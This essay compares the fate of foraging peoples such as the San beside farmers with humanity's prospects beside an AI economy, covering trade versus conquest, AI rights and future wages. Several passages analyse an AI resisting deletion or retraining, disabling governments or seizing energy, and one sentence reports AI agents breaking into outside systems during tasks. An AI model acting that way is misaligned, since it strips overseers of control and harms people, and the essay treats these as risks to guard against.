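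The militias, called commandos, consisted of farmers and their Khoikhoi servants. The Khoikhoi were herders whom the colonists had already dispossessed. Commandos looked for campfires at night, surrounded the sleeping band and attacked at dawn. A band seldom had more than eight men of fighting age, and a musket could hit a target at more than twice the range of a San bow. The largest commando, in 1774, had 250 men, who reported killing 503 San and capturing 239 while losing one settler. The next year, another commando shot hippopotamuses, left them on a riverbank as bait for the San, and came back before dawn and killed 122 of the people who had gathered there.

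The government in Cape Town had generally told commandos to spare San who did not fight, and it twice refused to let them kill everyone they met. On 5 June 1777, as San attacks increased, it gave them permission. Adhikari sees this mainly as approval of what the commandos were already doing. By his conservative estimate, they killed 300 to 400 San a year from about 1770 to 1798 and captured another 100.

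Over 28 years, that comes to between 8,400 and 11,200 deaths. If there had still been 30,000 San, the commandos would have killed 1.0 to 1.3% of them each year. There were probably far fewer by then, so the share was probably higher. In the models that Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues fitted to prehistoric foragers, populations grew by less than 1% a year. A population growing at that rate could not have replaced the people the commandos killed, let alone those who died of thirst and hunger after losing their springs.

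Commandos killed most of the San men, while farmers took women and children captive as servants. From 1775, the law bound captured children to their masters until the age of 25, and many never got away. Colonists usually called these captives "Hottentots", their name for the Khoikhoi. In time many came to see themselves that way, so they and their children survived but no longer as San.

San resistance stopped the colony's advance for three decades and forced some farmers to retreat. Britain took over the colony from the Dutch East India Company in 1795 and tried to end the war. Official records cited in Adhikari's book *The Anatomy of a South African Genocide* (2010) show 2,480 San killed in the last decade of Company rule and 367 in the first decade after it. The British also closed Bushmanland, a semi-desert that farmers thought nearly worthless, to colonists, and encouraged farmers to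 give the San sheep and goats. Most of the San ate the animals because they were hungry, they had a duty to share food, and stronger neighbours raided those who tried to keep a herd. Settlers went on taking land and forcing San to work for them, with occasional massacres, and by the end of the nineteenth century almost nothing remained of Cape San society.

### What differed where foragers survived

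San hunters had lived beside the herders for roughly 1,600 years before the Dutch came. Smith reports that hunters near the coast kept making ostrich eggshell beads less than five millimetres across for well over a thousand years, while the herders' beads were larger. Larger beads became common at one hunters' site only about 400 years ago, which Smith takes as a sign that the herders were drawing the hunters into their society. By 1685, when the Dutch governor compared them to the poor of Europe, the hunters had lost standing but still existed as a group.

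Adhikari argues that the trekboers and other commercial stock farmers were more destructive than subsistence herders because they could sell their surplus. Subsistence herders had little reason to keep adding animals, so they moved into new land slowly. Conflict in Tasmania was limited until settlers began large-scale grazing in 1817. In both Tasmania and Victoria, which supplied wool to British mills, the Aboriginal population then fell by more than 80% within about 15 years. Commercial herders who weren't European could be just as destructive. The Griqua, a mostly Khoikhoi-speaking people, took up commercial herding in the 1810s and 1820s and then wiped out the San in their region just as thoroughly.

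However, the Cape does not fit this argument neatly. Adhikari himself describes the trekboers as living mainly off their own herds, with only a limited market for meat, yet they and their successors still destroyed the San, over nearly two centuries instead of 15 years. Market demand may therefore better explain how fast foragers lost their land than whether they lost it.

Where stock farmers and foragers did coexist, the farmers usually needed workers. In the Ghanzi district of what is now Botswana, a few isolated Boer families hired San, learned their languages and lived partly by hunting and gathering. The families left wide stretches of land unfenced, so the San could keep foraging. Cattle farmers in Western Australia also depended on Aboriginal workers, whom they treated harshly but had an interest in keeping alive.

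But demand for their labour did not reliably protect foragers. The pearling industry in Western Australia needed Aboriginal workers too, and its brutality helped destroy whole groups. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, officials thought the Damara made useful servants and spared them, but pursued a policy of exterminating the San even during an acute labour shortage. San who survived ended up in servitude on settlers' farms. The African Mirror reports that when Namibia introduced a minimum wage after independence in 1990, keeping them was no longer profitable for farmers.

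Smith adds space as another condition. San who could retreat from herders and farmers kept their independence or resisted strongly, while those surrounded by food producers became subordinate. At the Cape, retreat usually led into drier country or another people's territory.

### How AI systems differ from farmers

Humans build AI systems and can shape their aims, whereas no foraging people had any say in what farmers wanted. This is the largest difference in humans' favour, but it helps only as far as the training methods work. Developers can train a system to behave well in the situations they test, but they cannot yet be sure what it will do in others. The people who train a system also choose which aims to train for, and they may not have everyone's interests in mind.

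People and firms currently own AI systems, which benefits them and anyone with a claim on their income, such as shareholders or citizens of a state that taxes it. For everyone else, having a human owner makes little difference. The Dutch company, for example, collected rent on San land and gave the San none of it.

AI labour can grow much faster than a farming population, and that speed harms humans. A farming population that grows at 2% a year takes about 350 years to multiply a thousandfold. If the stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow that much in ten years. Factories and power stations limit the pace, but AI labour can grow without waiting for children to grow up. Foragers often had centuries to find new trading partners or move away, and humans might have much less time. Copying also makes skills less scarce. The Balese valued an Efe man's ability to get honey from a tree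 because few of them could match it. Once one AI system has learned a skill, its developer can run that system on every available chip.

AI systems need electricity, not food. A data centre has no use for game or fertile soil as such, so it competes with people less directly than cattle farmers competed with the San. But it also has no use for meat, which Efe and Mbuti hunters traded for much of their food. Deserts, which kept farmers out, may also suit solar panels very well, so land that protected foragers from farming would not necessarily protect people from AI.

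Humans would not catch new diseases from AI systems, because the two share no biology. This is an advantage, since epidemics often killed more foragers than settlers did, sometimes before the two groups had met. Smallpox struck the Khoikhoi in 1713, while colonists were taking their land. The lack of marriage between humans and AI systems is harder to judge. Foragers usually disappeared into farming societies through marriage, so its absence should help humans stay separate. But marriage also gave foragers relatives among the farmers, and descendants even where their own society ended. The Rhine–Meuse wetland people took in farmers' daughters for centuries, yet about half their ancestry still came from foragers. Humans who died out beside an AI economy would leave no such descendants.

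Unlike the foragers, and unlike the horses that engines replaced, humans also begin as the owners of nearly everything. Humans hold the land titles, staff the courts and command the armies, whereas colonial law seldom recognised that the San owned anything. This is a strong starting position, but property protects its owners only if they can defend it or someone else will defend it for them. The Khoikhoi owned large herds when the Dutch arrived. In 1699 the Dutch East India Company lifted its ban on colonists trading with them for livestock, and armed gangs used the opportunity to rob them. Within a few years most Khoikhoi in the south-western Cape had lost their animals, and by 1725 they had no independent society left there. The San, who had no herds to steal, held out much longer.

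Humans also number eight billion, too many to be surrounded and killed in their sleep like a band of twenty, and too many to go unnoticed in an AI economy. But their number makes refuge harder. A few hundred people can live on land that nobody else wants, while feeding eight billion takes a large share of the world's good farmland. Eight billion people also do not act as one group. Khoikhoi servants often made up most of a settler commando against the San, partly because San raiders had killed so many Khoikhoi herdsmen.

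### Who makes the decisions

The forager record applies differently to two possible kinds of AI economy. In a human-run AI economy, some people own and govern the systems, which carry out their wishes. In an autonomous AI economy, the systems act for themselves, regardless of who legally owns them.

In a human-run AI economy, the dominant population would be the owners and their machines, and most other people would be in the position of the foragers. The findings about unequal relations between people therefore apply. The Agta could reach officials only through their trading partners, and they lost those partners when newcomers had no need of the Agta. People without AI systems might depend on owners who no longer needed their work. But the owners would still be human, so they could marry other people, feel sympathy for them and lose elections to them. The humanitarian movement in Britain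 did much to shape British policy at the Cape, and official killing fell sharply, but the policy did not save San society.

Much of this would not apply in an autonomous AI economy. Kinship would play no part, and sympathy would exist only if training had produced something like it. The findings that would still apply concern resources and power: how much each side takes from the other, what each could do without the other, whether some land is useless to the stronger side, and whether taking things by force is easy. The trekboers' hold on the springs shows that a small population can put pressure on a larger one by controlling something everyone needs.

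One form could also turn into the other without any change in ownership. The Dutch East India Company governed the Cape until 1795 and did not set out to destroy the San. But frontier defence cost money and the colony never made a profit, so the company let the trekboers fight with their own horses and guns. Local officers could call out commandos and only had to report afterwards. The company had less control over the farmers the farther they moved from Cape Town. Farmers who rebelled in one district in 1795 demanded the right to keep San captives and their descendants as slaves for ever. People who hand over decisions to AI systems to save money could similarly lose control while remaining the legal owners.

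### Conditions, not probabilities

We can't estimate humanity's chances by counting how many foraging peoples lasted, because nobody knows how many disappeared without a record. The known cases are also not a random sample. Adhikari's 2014 volume started from the idea that commercial stock farmers tend to destroy foragers, and its planned studies of Patagonia, Queensland and Asia never appeared. The cases are not independent either. Leading Tasmanian farmers moved their operations to Victoria from about 1834, so what happened in Victoria was partly a continuation of what had happened in Tasmania.

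Even a complete count of forager cases would only describe how foragers fared beside farmers. AI systems differ from farmers in ways that could improve or worsen humans' chances. Training might make AI systems far safer neighbours than the trekboers were, or their growth might leave too little time to correct a mistake. We can't tell from the history of foragers how much weight each difference deserves.

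The record is more useful for testing claims that a particular arrangement will protect humans. Anyone who expects people to be safe because an AI economy will need their work has to explain why those people would not end up like the San on Namibia's farms once employing them was no longer profitable. Anyone who relies on property rights has to say who would enforce them against the AI economy, and what the enforcer would have to give up to do so.

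## Would an AI economy gain more from trading with humans than from taking what they have?

Farmers in Luzon could raise their own pigs, yet they bought wild pig from the Agta for generations. A buyer who can make everything with less effort than the seller may still gain by buying, because effort put into one product can't go into another. Economists say the seller has a comparative advantage in a product if the seller gives up less of other goods to make it than the buyer would. David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Some people now use it to argue that AI systems would trade with humans even if they could do every job better.

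*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short post by Stuart Armstrong, illustrates the idea with energy. A person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI needs far less energy for both, but it gives up four hamburgers for each video it makes, while the person gives up only one. If the person makes a video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers, the person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20. Any price between one and four hamburgers per video would leave both better off.

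However, the AI would gain far more by taking the person's energy. Trade saves it 10 joules, but taking the 10,000 joules that the person spends on one video would give it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos.

The risk of failure might still deter the AI. If the person can make 100 videos a day, the AI saves 1,000 joules from a day's trade but would get a million from a day's theft. If it loses only that day's trade when a theft fails, it gains more by stealing whenever the chance of success is above one in a thousand. (Armstrong's figure is one in fifty thousand, which leaves out the lost trade.) If failure also brings a fine of a million joules, the AI gains more by stealing only if the theft is more likely than not to succeed. Most of the protection therefore comes from the fine. Armstrong concludes that comparative advantage will lead an AI to trade with people who already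 have protective guarantees, but gives no extra security to people without them.

Trade between countries is weak evidence against this conclusion, because countries have reasons not to invade each other that an AI economy may lack. Much of a country's wealth lies in its people, whom an invader would have to win over, and its infrastructure, which an invader would have to rebuild. War also damages the attacker, and leaders have to persuade their own public to support it. Countries are also rarely more productive than their neighbours at everything, let alone by the factors of 500 and 2,000 in the example.

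### Horses and Native Americans

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts Ricardo's reasoning but denies that it would save humans from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. In his example, two countries make hot dogs and buns, and trade saves the more productive country one hour of work in 26 and the other five hours in 50. This arithmetic assumes that both countries' workers will continue to exist. Horses had no such guarantee when cars replaced them, because their work was not always worth the hay they ate. Native Americans could not rely on trade to keep their land either, because their labour was not necessarily worth more to Europeans than the land was.

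The number of horses in the United States fell from around 20 million in the 1910s to fewer than 5 million around 1960. It has partly recovered since, mainly because people enjoy riding. The decline is not evidence that comparative advantage fails, because horses were never trading partners. Ricardo compared trading with being left alone, so each side had to own itself and be free to refuse a bad bargain. Horses could not leave their owners and live on their own pasture.

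Native Americans traded furs and deerskins for European goods on a large scale, and settlers still took most of their land. Farmers around Casiguran also bought meat and labour from the Agta and took their fields. A stronger side can take labour as well as land, as the trekboers did when they seized San territory and kept captives as servants. In each case the stronger side could get more by force than by trade, even though the weaker side had something worth buying.

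*What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) describes the horse comparison as one of the most common responses to an earlier essay, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all economically valuable work that people do. The earlier essay argues that humans can specialise, build up capital and find new ways to work with machines, and that they will control the wealth AI creates. That last claim assumes the security that Armstrong thinks trade cannot provide. Even with that security, as *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out, comparative advantage determines who should do which job, not how much the job pays.

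### A game without rights

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law could make trade more attractive than conflict. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as corporations can.

The argument concerns AIs whose goals conflict with human goals and which can anticipate what people will do. Their power is "moderate", meaning that humans can't reliably control them but they would run a real risk by attacking humans. Under current law, such an AI is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to delete or retrain it, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has reason to resist, and also to disable police and governments, since they would side with the owner. Replacing the AI would benefit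 the company, but everyone would bear the risk that it resists.

Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between humans and AI in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by humans might mean shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an attack by the AI means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. The table gives the value of each outcome to each side, in invented units.

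| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If it leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The result depends on the order of the payoffs, not their exact size. It requires that a successful attack captures a lot, that fighting destroys a lot, and that attacking is better than holding back when the other side attacks.

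A right not to be deleted is an obvious remedy, but the peace it would create is fragile. Humans could make an AI work mainly for them but keep it running, an outcome Salib and Goldstein value at 3,500 for humans and 1,500 for the AI. The AI would accept, because fighting back would bring it only 1,000. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide. No division would work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to obey and humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Humans would also have to keep giving something up to honor their promise, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep it.

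### Why small trades might keep the peace

Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because no court would be left to punish a successful attacker. Courts can enforce smaller bargains, such as computing time in exchange for a new vaccine. Without enforcement, a buyer who already has the goods would do best to keep the money, and a seller who expects this won't deliver. If the seller can sue, both do better by keeping the bargain. Salib and Goldstein assign each side a value of 3 if they trade and 1 if they don't.

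The right to contract would be useless to an AI if its owner could take its earnings, so the AI would also need the right to own property. It would need to be able to sue over deliberate harm too, or people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of the merchants it imprisoned. Foreign merchants could not recover what those prisoners owed them and became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

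Each trade brings a side only 3, while a successful attack brings 5,000. But an attack can succeed only once and trade can continue, so after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than 5,000. Peace is then the better choice for each side if it expects the other to keep it too. A side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend granting the rights before AIs are dangerous, so that AIs have reason to expect peace.

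They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of war find that countries that depend on each other economically fight less. But these groups were far more equal in power than humans and a much stronger AI would be, and none of them could manufacture replacements for its trading partners.

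The calculation of 1,667 trades also makes peace look easier than it would be. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned. A real attacker could keep its past earnings, so only the prospect of future trade would deter it. If there is a 0.1% chance in each round that trade will end anyway, perhaps because a new machine can do the humans' work, future trade is worth only 3,000. The chance has to be below 0.06% for trade to be worth more than an attack. Similarly, if an AI valued each round 0.1% less than the one before, even endless trade would be worth only 3,000 to it. More rounds would not make up for that impatience, although Salib and Goldstein write that they generally would.

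A larger problem is that the model treats conquest as a one-time gain, when land and power stations go on producing after someone seizes them. In Armstrong's example, trade with one person saves the AI 1,000 joules a day, while seizing that person's energy supply would bring in a million joules a day, so trade would never catch up, however long it lasted. Repeated trade favours peace only if people's work is worth more each day than what the AI could produce from their resources, or if an attack would use up or destroy enough of the AI's own resources to make up the difference.

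### What humans could sell

Humans could sell land, energy or computers to AIs, but Salib and Goldstein accept that this would sustain trade only until the AIs had bought what they wanted. After that, peace would depend on humans selling their labour. Humans might stay better than AIs at some jobs, such as delicate manual work or tasks with little training data, for longer than people expect. AIs trained on human writing might also prefer to have humans do certain things, though Salib and Goldstein call this speculative. They think AIs will probably become more efficient than humans at every job eventually.

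From then on, humans could rely only on comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose sole aim is to find prime numbers. It could maintain its own servers by controlling robots, but that would use computing time it could spend searching for primes. It might therefore offer people something, perhaps the formula for a vaccine, in exchange for doing the maintenance. Since there are infinitely many primes, the AI would always have a better use for its computing time than maintenance.

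Whether the AI would hire anyone depends on which resource is scarce. Suppose chips are scarce, and a robot needs two chip-hours to repair a server, while producing a technician's pay for the same job takes 0.1 chip-hours. Hiring the technician then frees 1.9 chip-hours for finding primes. Now suppose energy is scarce, and the robot uses one kilowatt-hour for the job, while supporting the technician for that time takes five. The AI would then lose four kilowatt-hours by hiring the technician. It would also want the energy that the technician uses outside work. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark."

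Armstrong's example is of this second kind, because the person and the AI both run on energy and the AI can always use more. If energy were plentiful and chips scarce, the person's 10,000 joules would be worth little to the AI, while help that saved computing time could be worth a lot. Salib and Goldstein's optimism therefore depends on AIs running short of something humans can live without.

### Can an AI replace its trading partners?

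In Ricardo's model of trade, each country has a fixed number of workers, so workers making wine cannot also make cloth. An AI economy can add workers by copying them. If a Balese farmer could have produced another skilled honey-gatherer in an afternoon, for less food than an Efe man ate, the Efe would soon have lost their honey trade.

Yudkowsky illustrates the problem by imagining someone trying to sell an Oreo cookie to a billionaire for $77. The sale will happen only if the billionaire values the cookie at $77 or more and can't get one more cheaply elsewhere. An AI that can build a machine to do a job has an alternative to hiring a human, and the machine's costs may keep falling while humans still need to eat.

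Salib and Goldstein reply that copies need hardware and electricity. An AI whose chips are all busy can't run another copy without interrupting something, so people who save it computing time are still useful. This is a good answer as long as chips are the limit. But an AI economy short of chips would have good reason to build more chip factories, and once chips are plentiful, the next limit may be energy or land. Salib and Goldstein point out that a capable AI might instead develop fusion power, which would leave chips as the scarce resource. We can't work out from comparative advantage alone which would run short first.

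They also think the law should not give AIs a right to reproduce or improve themselves. Such limits could preserve a need for human workers, but the economy would lose some of the output that more or better AIs would have produced. Like a closed forest, the limits would be a refuge created by rule, and someone would have to enforce them against anyone who would profit from breaking them.

The simple examples also leave out the time an AI would spend explaining each job, waiting for a much slower worker and checking the result. If this took two chip-hours per repair, the AI would gain nothing even from unpaid help.

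### Why people do not trade with ants

People do not trade with ants, and sceptics often cite this to dismiss trade between humans and a superintelligence. One reply is that people would gain from trading with ants if they could. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive other insects away from crops or stay out of kitchens. A million ants, each eating two milligrams of food a day, would eat about two kilograms a day, and that much sugar costs a few dollars. People don't make this offer because they cannot explain it to the ants, and the ants could not keep to an agreement, but AI systems can already talk to people.

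The reply is right that a large difference in ability does not by itself rule out useful exchange. But humans cannot cheaply match the skills of the ants in this argument, because nobody can build a robot as small, capable and cheap to run. An AI economy might be able to build a cheaper substitute for every human worker. It might also alter humans instead of bargaining with them, as humans bred wolves into dogs that obey commands.

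Foragers are a better test case than ants because they and farmers could talk to each other. Many spoke the same language or closely related ones. Communication made the partnerships in the Ituri possible, but it did not protect the Agta from neighbours who wanted their fields. It makes trade possible without making it more profitable than force, and it also makes threats possible. If people could talk to ants, they would gladly offer to spare them in return for leaving a house. The ants would be better off accepting, but they would still lose the house.

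### How much power would make trade unnecessary?

Salib and Goldstein do not expect trade to restrain an AI that could defeat humans with almost no losses. They argue that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do that, since even a likely winner has to consider what a war would destroy. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of all resources. Fighting would leave each side with 40% of the original resources on average, so each would prefer any settlement that gave it more.

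By the same arithmetic, humans would keep much less if their odds were worse. If the AI had a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2% of resources, it could expect to end up with 93.1% of all resources by fighting. Ignoring gains from later trade, it would accept peace only if humans kept no more than 6.9%. Humans start out owning nearly everything, so even a peaceful settlement could require them to give up most of it.

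Humans could improve their position by making war more destructive for the AI. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more than people. If war would destroy half of all resources instead of 2%, the AI in the example could expect to end up with only 47.5% of them by fighting, so it would accept a settlement that left humans with up to 52.5%. This works only if the AI cannot disable the system first and believes that humans would use it.

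Rights could also make an eventual conflict worse. A moderately powerful AI might trade peacefully for years, spend its earnings on chips and weapons, and attack once it no longer needed human workers. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence. They would also require AIs to disclose how they use their computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI gain power, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

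An AI with property has something to lose, so these penalties could deter it if it expected to get caught. But in 2026, AI agents from several developers entered outside organisations' computer systems without permission while pursuing assigned tasks. This suggests that AI systems do not yet reliably respect other people's property when doing so would hinder their goals. Salib and Goldstein's courts could deal with individual violations of this kind. If an AI were strong enough to take over the courts, however, human property would be safe only while the AI expected to lose more than it gained by seizing it.

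## What would human work pay in an AI economy?

Even in a peaceful AI economy, people could lose their livelihoods if they became unprofitable to employ, as the San on Namibia's farms did. Comparative advantage could still leave them some work, but that work might not pay enough to buy food.

Economists disagree about how much human work would pay in an AI economy. Average wages end up higher than before AI in one model, but in another they fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest pay a person can survive on.

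### Pay tied to the cost of computing

Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with AGI, in which computers can do any kind of work if they have enough compute (the computing capacity on which AI systems run). Where the work is physical, the computers control machines. For each kind of work,

work done = people + compute / α

where α is the amount of compute it takes to match one person. If matching a bookkeeper takes 10 units, then three bookkeepers and 50 units of compute do the work of eight bookkeepers.

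Restrepo calls work a "bottleneck" if holding the amount of it fixed would either stop the economy from growing or make the work's price rise without limit. Producing energy, delivering goods and doing research are likely examples. Work is "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it. Restrepo suggests hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics as examples.

As compute grows, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. If only people delivered goods, for example, deliveries would be limited to what a fixed number of people could manage, while factories kept doubling their output. People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and some supplementary work may stay entirely human.

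From then on, a worker earns the value of the compute that the work saves. Suppose that one more unit of compute adds $4,000 a year to the economy's output. A bookkeeper whose work saves 10 units earns $40,000. If the bookkeeper can also do plumbing, which takes 15 units to match, they can earn $60,000 instead. People therefore earn the most by doing whichever work they can do that takes the most compute to copy. Supplementary jobs that stay human pay less than the value of the compute they save, because at a higher wage employers would switch to AI. They stay human only because so many people compete for them that wages are low.

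Adding more compute then makes the economy richer without raising pay. If compute doubles, output roughly doubles, but one more unit still adds $4,000 and a bookkeeper still saves 10 units. Labour's share of income therefore shrinks towards zero. It is at most one half when the economy has just enough compute to replace every worker, and at most about 0.1% when it has a thousand times that much. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually reach 10<sup>54</sup> operations per second, compared with about 10<sup>28</sup> for all human brains together, using the highest estimate Restrepo gives for a single brain.

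### Why average wages could still rise

Workers can receive a tiny share of a huge economy and still earn more than before. Restrepo argues that AGI cannot lower total wages by imagining a zone without AI. Suppose that 1,000 typical workers earned $50 million a year in total before AI. They could move to the zone, work as they used to and again produce $50 million. Now suppose the AI economy paid them only $40 million. In a competitive market, workers are paid what their work adds to output, so moving them to the zone would raise total output by $10 million. But in an efficient economy no such move could raise output, so the workers must already earn at least $50 million.

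This argument applies to the total pay of all workers, and some could still lose badly. A person with a scarce skill earns extra pay until AI learns the last task that requires it. Restrepo expects such losses to be sudden if compute is plentiful and AI's abilities limit automation. If compute is the limit, employers automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks.

The thought experiment also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. But people in the zone would need land, energy and minerals too, and would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this but thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

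In *Discussion*, a reply published with Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain. Restrepo's thought experiment compares full automation with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. Going from partial to full automation could lower wages even if going from none to full would raise them. They also note that wages have historically fallen when machines took over the most expert part of a job. And if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power, they might not let workers earn the full value of what they produce.

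Thompson and colleagues also question whether compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–13. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown, but they too have limits. The economists cite an analysis of computer vision, which found that for many tasks human labour would stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of using language models has recently fallen much faster than that.

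### A wage ceiling of $50,000

Suppose AI can do a certain office job for $50,000 a year in computing costs. Someone who can do only that job cannot earn more than $50,000, because the AI would then cost less than the worker. This maximum wage falls as AI gets cheaper.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall of 5- to 10-fold a year. The table shows what would happen to the ceiling at each rate, and how far the price of compute would have to rise to cancel two years of the fall.

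| Yearly fall in cost | Ceiling after one year | After two years | After three years | Rise in compute price that cancels two years' fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | $3,846 | $296 | $23 | 169-fold |
| 10-fold | $5,000 | $500 | $50 | 100-fold |
| 5-fold | $10,000 | $2,000 | $400 | 25-fold |

Compute prices sometimes rise. Jeong Seung-pil (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the rent for an H100, an AI chip released in 2022, rose 22% in a month, to $3.28 an hour, because newer chips were in short supply. Twelve such months in a row would raise the rent about 11-fold, enough to cancel a year of the slower falls but not quite a 13-fold fall. Such a run is unlikely, because the rent fluctuated a lot within the month.

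The real ceiling would probably fall more slowly than the table suggests. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, and that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. A test score also leaves out much of the cost of using AI in a job, such as repeating failed attempts and having someone check the result. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies have been using investors' money to sell at a loss, so part of the price decline may reflect a subsidy. When the work needs a robot, the employer also has to pay for the machine.

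A low ceiling on dollar wages would matter less if prices fell too. If food and housing also cost 169 times less after two years, a worker on $296 would live as well as before. AI could plausibly make legal advice or software that cheap, but it is harder to do the same for food and housing because they require land.

### Can a shortage of compute keep people employed?

Noah Smith thinks people could earn good wages even if AI did every job better. He argues this in his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* from the fact that AI needs compute and human workers do not. In his example, a certain amount of compute lets an AI do an hour of medical work worth $1,000, while a human doctor produces $200 worth in the same time. But the AI could use the same compute to do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000 of output, so the AI does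 the engineering and the human sees the patient.

In Restrepo's terms, matching the human doctor takes a fifth of that compute, which is worth $400 while there is engineering to do, so the doctor's $200 of work is worth buying. If data centres multiply until the best remaining use of the full amount is worth only $500, a fifth of it is worth $100, and the doctor can earn no more than that.

Smith replies that compute would not lose value in this way. A society made rich by AI would want more of everything, so the most valuable uses of AI would become more valuable. People with incomes in the millions might also pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

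In Restrepo's basic model, by contrast, the value of a unit of compute settles at a fixed level however rich society becomes. In an extended version, AI also does research, which makes every unit of compute and every worker more productive. If compute grows at 30% a year and technology at half that rate, wages grow at 15% and output at 45%. Wages then rise without limit, even though labour's share of output still goes to zero. Smith's optimism is therefore justified only if technology keeps improving after AI can do every job, and does so fast enough to outweigh any further fall in the compute needed to replace a person.

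It also depends on compute being hard to make. In *Our latest work* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Smith expects chip factories to remain the limit on compute because the cost of building one has doubled about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. If energy became the limit, Smith writes, owners of AI could bid up energy prices until people could not afford fuel or food.

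Markets have had similar effects before. Smith mentions the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short, and a late nineteenth-century famine in India that growing cash crops probably made worse. Smith expects most governments to step in before people starve, and favours legal limits on the land and energy that data centres may use.

### When land is fixed

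Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard equation for an economy's output:

output = A × L<sup>a</sup> × K<sup>b</sup> × W<sup>c</sup>

L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all the inputs doubles output. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output. An AI that can do any job counts as a worker.

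Suppose the exponents are 0.6 for labour (a), 0.3 for capital (b) and 0.1 for land (c). These numbers are invented. If AI makes both labour and capital a thousand times larger, output grows only about 500-fold, because land is fixed. Labour still receives 60% of output, but a thousand times as many workers share it, so the wage halves. If capital grows only a hundredfold, because roads and factories take longer to build than computers, the wage falls to a quarter of its original level.

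Better technology can make up for this. In the first case, doubling A would bring the wage back to where it started. Barnett thinks technological progress could keep wages steady or raise them for many years after AGI, because AIs would speed up research, but doubts that it could continue forever. Even at 1% a year, productivity would grow by a factor of 10<sup>129</sup> over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, adding more AIs lowers wages again.

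Barnett then asks how far wages could fall. When all workers were human, wages could not stay below what people needed to live, because people would die and labour would become scarcer. AIs do not need food, so their running costs can be lower. If a person needs $2,000 a year to stay alive, and an equally productive AI costs $500 a year to run, it is profitable to add AIs until a year of that work earns only $500, a quarter of what the person needs.

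Barnett guesses that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These figures are Barnett's own judgement, not results of the equation, and they take into account that laws might protect human workers and that customers might prefer them. They cover only wages, and Barnett expects that people could live comfortably on investments, welfare payments or charity.

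### What would have to become scarce

One reply to Barnett is that AI is capital, not labour. Power looms and goods trains also replaced workers, yet wages rose because the machines needed operators, cheaper goods sold in larger amounts, and new industries appeared. On this view, people will move up to managing AIs, and later to owning companies that AIs run. The comparison with looms fails once AI can do every job, including managing. A loom raises a weaver's pay because it needs a weaver to run it, but AI that needs no human help would compete with workers even if economists classed it as capital.

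The same reply makes a better argument, that Barnett's long run makes little sense. A civilisation close to the physical limits of technology could meet everyone's needs with almost no effort, so nobody would care what wages were. This is probably true of anything technology can make plentiful, but Barnett's equation gives a reason to doubt it for land.

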